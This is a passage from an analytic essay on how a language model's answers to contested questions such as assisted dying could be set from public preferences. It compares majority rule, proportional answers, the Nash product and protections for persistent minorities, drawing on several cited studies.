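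People in these studies judged answers or described a good model. They were not asked whether a 52 per cent majority should decide, or whether a model should divide its answers. Someone who approves of a balanced answer may still think the majority's view should prevail when the model has to take a side.

### Is there a right answer that the votes are evidence for?

People who argue about assisted dying offer reasons, and some change their minds when they hear better ones. That would be odd if they were only reporting tastes. Most people also believe that past majorities were wrong about slavery, which implies that a moral view can be mistaken. If assisted dying has a right answer, and people are more likely than chance to find it, then a vote among many people who judge independently is evidence for the majority's view.

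Someone can accept that there is a right answer but doubt that voters are independent or better than chance at finding it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as relevant evidence but not as the final standard. It describes moral reasoning as adjusting judgements about cases, general principles and background theories until they fit together, and suggests models could help by finding counterexamples and inconsistencies. On this view, a vote shows which arguments to examine but doesn't settle the question.

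People's views do seem to respond to discussion. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend in which 1,545 people in four countries debated how chatbots should behave. Where chatbot users and non-users disagreed, the gap generally narrowed. This is consistent with participants weighing reasons, though people can also converge because they want to agree. Views can also shift for weaker reasons. Many of the teams that OpenAI funded to collect public input on AI found that opinion changed frequently, even from day to day. If a 52–48 split could reverse by next week, it is poor evidence of a moral truth.

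Others think there is no right answer. Supporters of assisted dying may give more weight to a patient's control over their own life, and opponents to protecting people who might feel pressured to die. If neither weighting is mistaken, the vote shows only how many people hold each view, and how hard to push the model depends on what is fair.

### Must everyone get the same answer?

Stray and colleagues defend a shared answer because they would rather have one source that everyone trusts than several conflicting sources, each trusted by a different hostile group. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that training can draw on many people's views and still produce a single compromise. Cen, who worked on a study of chatbots' answers about elections, told Fortune (2025) that starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the conversation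 develop could be better than personalising a political answer at once.

The case for different answers is clearest when users can choose their model. Suppose supporters of assisted dying use a model that argues for it and opponents use one that argues against it. The outputs are 52 per cent "for" and 48 per cent "against", the same as under proportional first choices. But everyone gets their favourite, so the average value is 1 instead of 0.50. If the aim is to satisfy preferences, a random draw makes sense only when developers can't find out what the user wants.

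Current models offer less choice than their number suggests. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) compared 1,649 Americans with 23 models on ten dilemmas that each set two values against each other. In one, a user with little savings has had a bad day and wants a resignation letter. The model can write it at once, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through the financial consequences, which the researchers count as more helpful. About 37 per cent of people put autonomy or helpfulness first overall, but none of the models did.

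Mitic and colleagues calculate that two models, one devoted to honesty and the other to autonomy, would serve these people better than all 23 existing ones. The average shortfall from each person's ideal would fall from 0.140 to 0.074. The calculation assumes that satisfaction rises linearly with the weight a model gives to each value, and that everyone uses the model that suits them best. The researchers also prove that a small set of models cannot, in general, both give each person the best available match and serve every group equally well.

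Letting people choose among models can satisfy their preferences and still be bad for them. A supporter of assisted dying who always hears the case for it may never learn why a disability group opposes it. Users also have to know that alternatives exist. Most will keep the default, so developers who offer a choice still have to decide how the default model should answer. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone where values conflict, and suggests that future work could define several. One compromise is to give everyone the same balanced answer by default and one-sided answers on request.

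### May strength of conviction count?

Rawls's objection that strong feelings don't make a view more just applies to comparisons between people. It would be hard to justify giving "against" more weight because its supporters are angrier. But v compares one person's attitudes to different answers. If nearly everyone finds the balanced answer almost as good as their favourite, developers can consider that without deciding which side cares more.

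The Nash product, mentioned earlier as a way of multiplying benefits instead of adding them, works like this. Let u₁ be the value that a supporter of assisted dying can expect from the model's mixture of answers, and u₂ the value that an opponent can expect. Developers choose the mixture that maximises

u₁^0.52 · u₂^0.48

Doubling all the values on one side multiplies this by the same amount for every mixture, so the best mixture stays the same. Developers therefore don't need a common scale for the two sides, but they do need to agree that getting the opposing answer counts as zero.

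Suppose the model gives 52 per cent "for" and 48 per cent "against". Moving a small fraction of outputs to the balanced answer changes the logarithm of the product at a rate of 2v − 1, which is positive only if v is above 0.5. When v is below 0.5, the best mixture is 52 per cent "for", 48 per cent "against" and no balanced answers, the same as proportional first choices. When v is above 0.52, the best mixture is entirely balanced answers. Between those values, it contains both "for" and balanced answers. If v is 0.1, maximising the average instead would give "for" every time, and the 48 per cent would get nothing.

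Most people seem to find the product a better compromise than the sum. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked Americans to pick the best compromise among proposals affecting three groups of equal size. One proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and another might cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum of savings and the second the larger product. When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, 54 per cent of choices followed the product and 17 per cent the sum. With charts to help, 67 to 76 per cent followed the product. The word "compromise" may have encouraged people to share the benefits evenly, and medical costs are easier to compare than answers about assisted dying.

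Even v can reflect preferences that developers may not want to count. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". That objection is partly a wish about what other people should hear. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such wishes external preferences and argued that counting them doesn't treat people as equals. Developers who leave them out would have to ask how much people mind getting a balanced answer themselves, which is hard to separate from how much they mind others getting it.

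The formula for combining ratings can also give a few strong opinions a lot of weight. In one version of the scoring that Hitzig and colleagues use, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that one person rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average.

### Which rule follows from which answers

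If there is a right answer and the votes are good evidence for it, giving different users different answers only means that more of them get the wrong one, so the question about a shared answer makes no difference. Strength of conviction should then count only if people who feel surer are more often right. If the votes aren't good evidence, because there is no right answer or because voters can't be relied on to find it, the questions about a shared answer and strength of conviction both matter.

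| Are the votes evidence of a right answer? | Same answer for everyone? | May strength count? | Rule | Result on assisted dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | No | Majority rule, or log-odds to measure how much better an answer is | "For", or 52, 30 and 18 per cent |
| Yes | Either | Yes | Majority rule with votes weighted by reliability | Whichever side has more reliable voters |
| No | Yes | No | Majority rule | "For" |
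| No | Yes | Yes | Highest average value | Balanced if v is above 0.52, otherwise "for" |
| No | No | No | Proportional first choices, by users' own choice where possible | 52, 0 and 48 per cent |
| No | No | Yes | Nash product | Balanced if v is above 0.52; 52, 0 and 48 per cent if it is below 0.5 |

May's theorem applies in the third row because the model has to give a single answer and can use only the votes to choose it. In the fourth row, someone who prefers the Nash product to the average would choose the balanced answer even if v were 0.1, because either one-sided answer leaves a whole group with nothing.

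The plain share also suits someone who answers no to all three questions, if they think every vote on a pair should have equal influence, rather than that every person has a claim to their favourite answer. But they need a reason to keep part of the reference model's behaviour, since the result depends so much on it.

Restraint has no row because it suits developers who think they have no authority to answer these questions for everyone else. If they only withhold the push, they keep whatever mixture the reference model had. If they follow a written policy, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, they can make the balanced answer the default without knowing v. *Justice After Identity* warns that a model trained this way can seem wise merely because it has learned a restrained, institutional vocabulary. A balanced answer on assisted dying therefore has to give the strongest arguments on each side, including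 those the other side finds offensive.

### The same split on a factual question

Now suppose the user asks whether other suicides fell in places that legalised assisted dying. People rank "yes", a balanced answer and "no" in the same two orders, again splitting 52 to 48. The outputs in the first table stay the same, because those rules use only the votes. But if good statistics exist, the model should report what they show, even if 52 or even 90 per cent of people believe otherwise.

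On the moral question, "for" gives 52 per cent of people what they want, so the balanced answer is better on average if v is above 0.52. On the factual question, "yes" is right or wrong for everyone. If the votes were the only evidence, the balanced answer would therefore be better on average only if v were above the probability that the majority is right. If 1,000 independent voters, each right 51 per cent of the time, split 520 to 480, that probability is 83 per cent by the jury formula. If most of the voters had read the same misleading article, the probability could be below one half.

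Truthfulness was also the most common request in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study. About 49 per cent of people asked for it, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other value. But some meant that the model should give sources, others that it should give expert opinion, and others that it should include unpopular views. Stray and colleagues suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret the facts. Developers will therefore often have to divide a question into parts. A good answer on assisted dying might state firmly what the suicide figures show, say how reliable they are, and then set out both sides on whether the practice is right.

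### When the same people always lose

Suppose, finally, that the model faces 20 contested moral questions and the same 48 per cent of people are in the minority on all of them. Under majority rule, the other 52 per cent get their favourite answer every time and the minority never does. If each person's views on different questions were unrelated, everyone could expect to be in the majority about ten times, and any one person's chance of being in the minority on all 20 would be about one in 2.4 million.

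If the model chose between the two groups' favourite answers in proportion to group size on each question, people in the larger group would get their favourite about 10.4 times on average, and those in the smaller group 9.6 times. Developers who want everyone to get the same answers could instead divide the questions between the groups. Suppose the majority cares more about ten of the questions and the minority cares more about the other ten. Each person values their favourite answer at 1 on the ten questions their group cares more about and at 0.2 on the rest. Majority rule is then worth 12 to each person in the majority and nothing to the others, which averages 6.2 across everyone. Letting each group decide its own ten questions is worth 10 to everyone. Balanced answers on all 20 would be worth 10.8 to everyone if v were 0.9, but only 1.2 if it were 0.1.

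No transform can divide questions between groups in this way, because a transform uses the share on one pair of responses at a time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises a similar problem for voting itself. Someone may want a system to avoid placing harms disproportionately on protected groups, but a vote on a single case can't express this demand because it applies to the whole rule. Developers would need to know which votes came from the same people.

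In US politics, different people are probably in the minority on different issues. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues gave their positions on four issues, and they did not consistently take the liberal or the conservative side. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main political divide. Many people who lose on one issue would therefore win on another.

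A smaller group can still lose regularly. About 19 per cent of the people Mitic and colleagues studied put autonomy first, but none of the 23 models did. In five of the six model families, the weight on autonomy fell across successive versions. Sometimes even a majority loses. In a dilemma about satire, 74 per cent of people favoured autonomy, the largest majority in the study, but most of the models chose the other option.

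Stray and colleagues propose a rule that gives small groups more protection. The model should give the answer that both sides approve of equally, chosen from those that can't be improved for one side without becoming worse for the other. The balanced answer came closest to this on 60 per cent of their issues. Group size doesn't matter under this rule, so the 48 per cent would have as much influence as the 52 per cent, and a group of 10 per cent would have as much as one of 90. Developers then have to decide which groups are large enough to count as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that guarantees representation to any group with similar views that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides the answer can include. If an answer had room for five sides, a group would need 20 per cent of the population to be guaranteed a place, and people who put autonomy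 first would just miss it.
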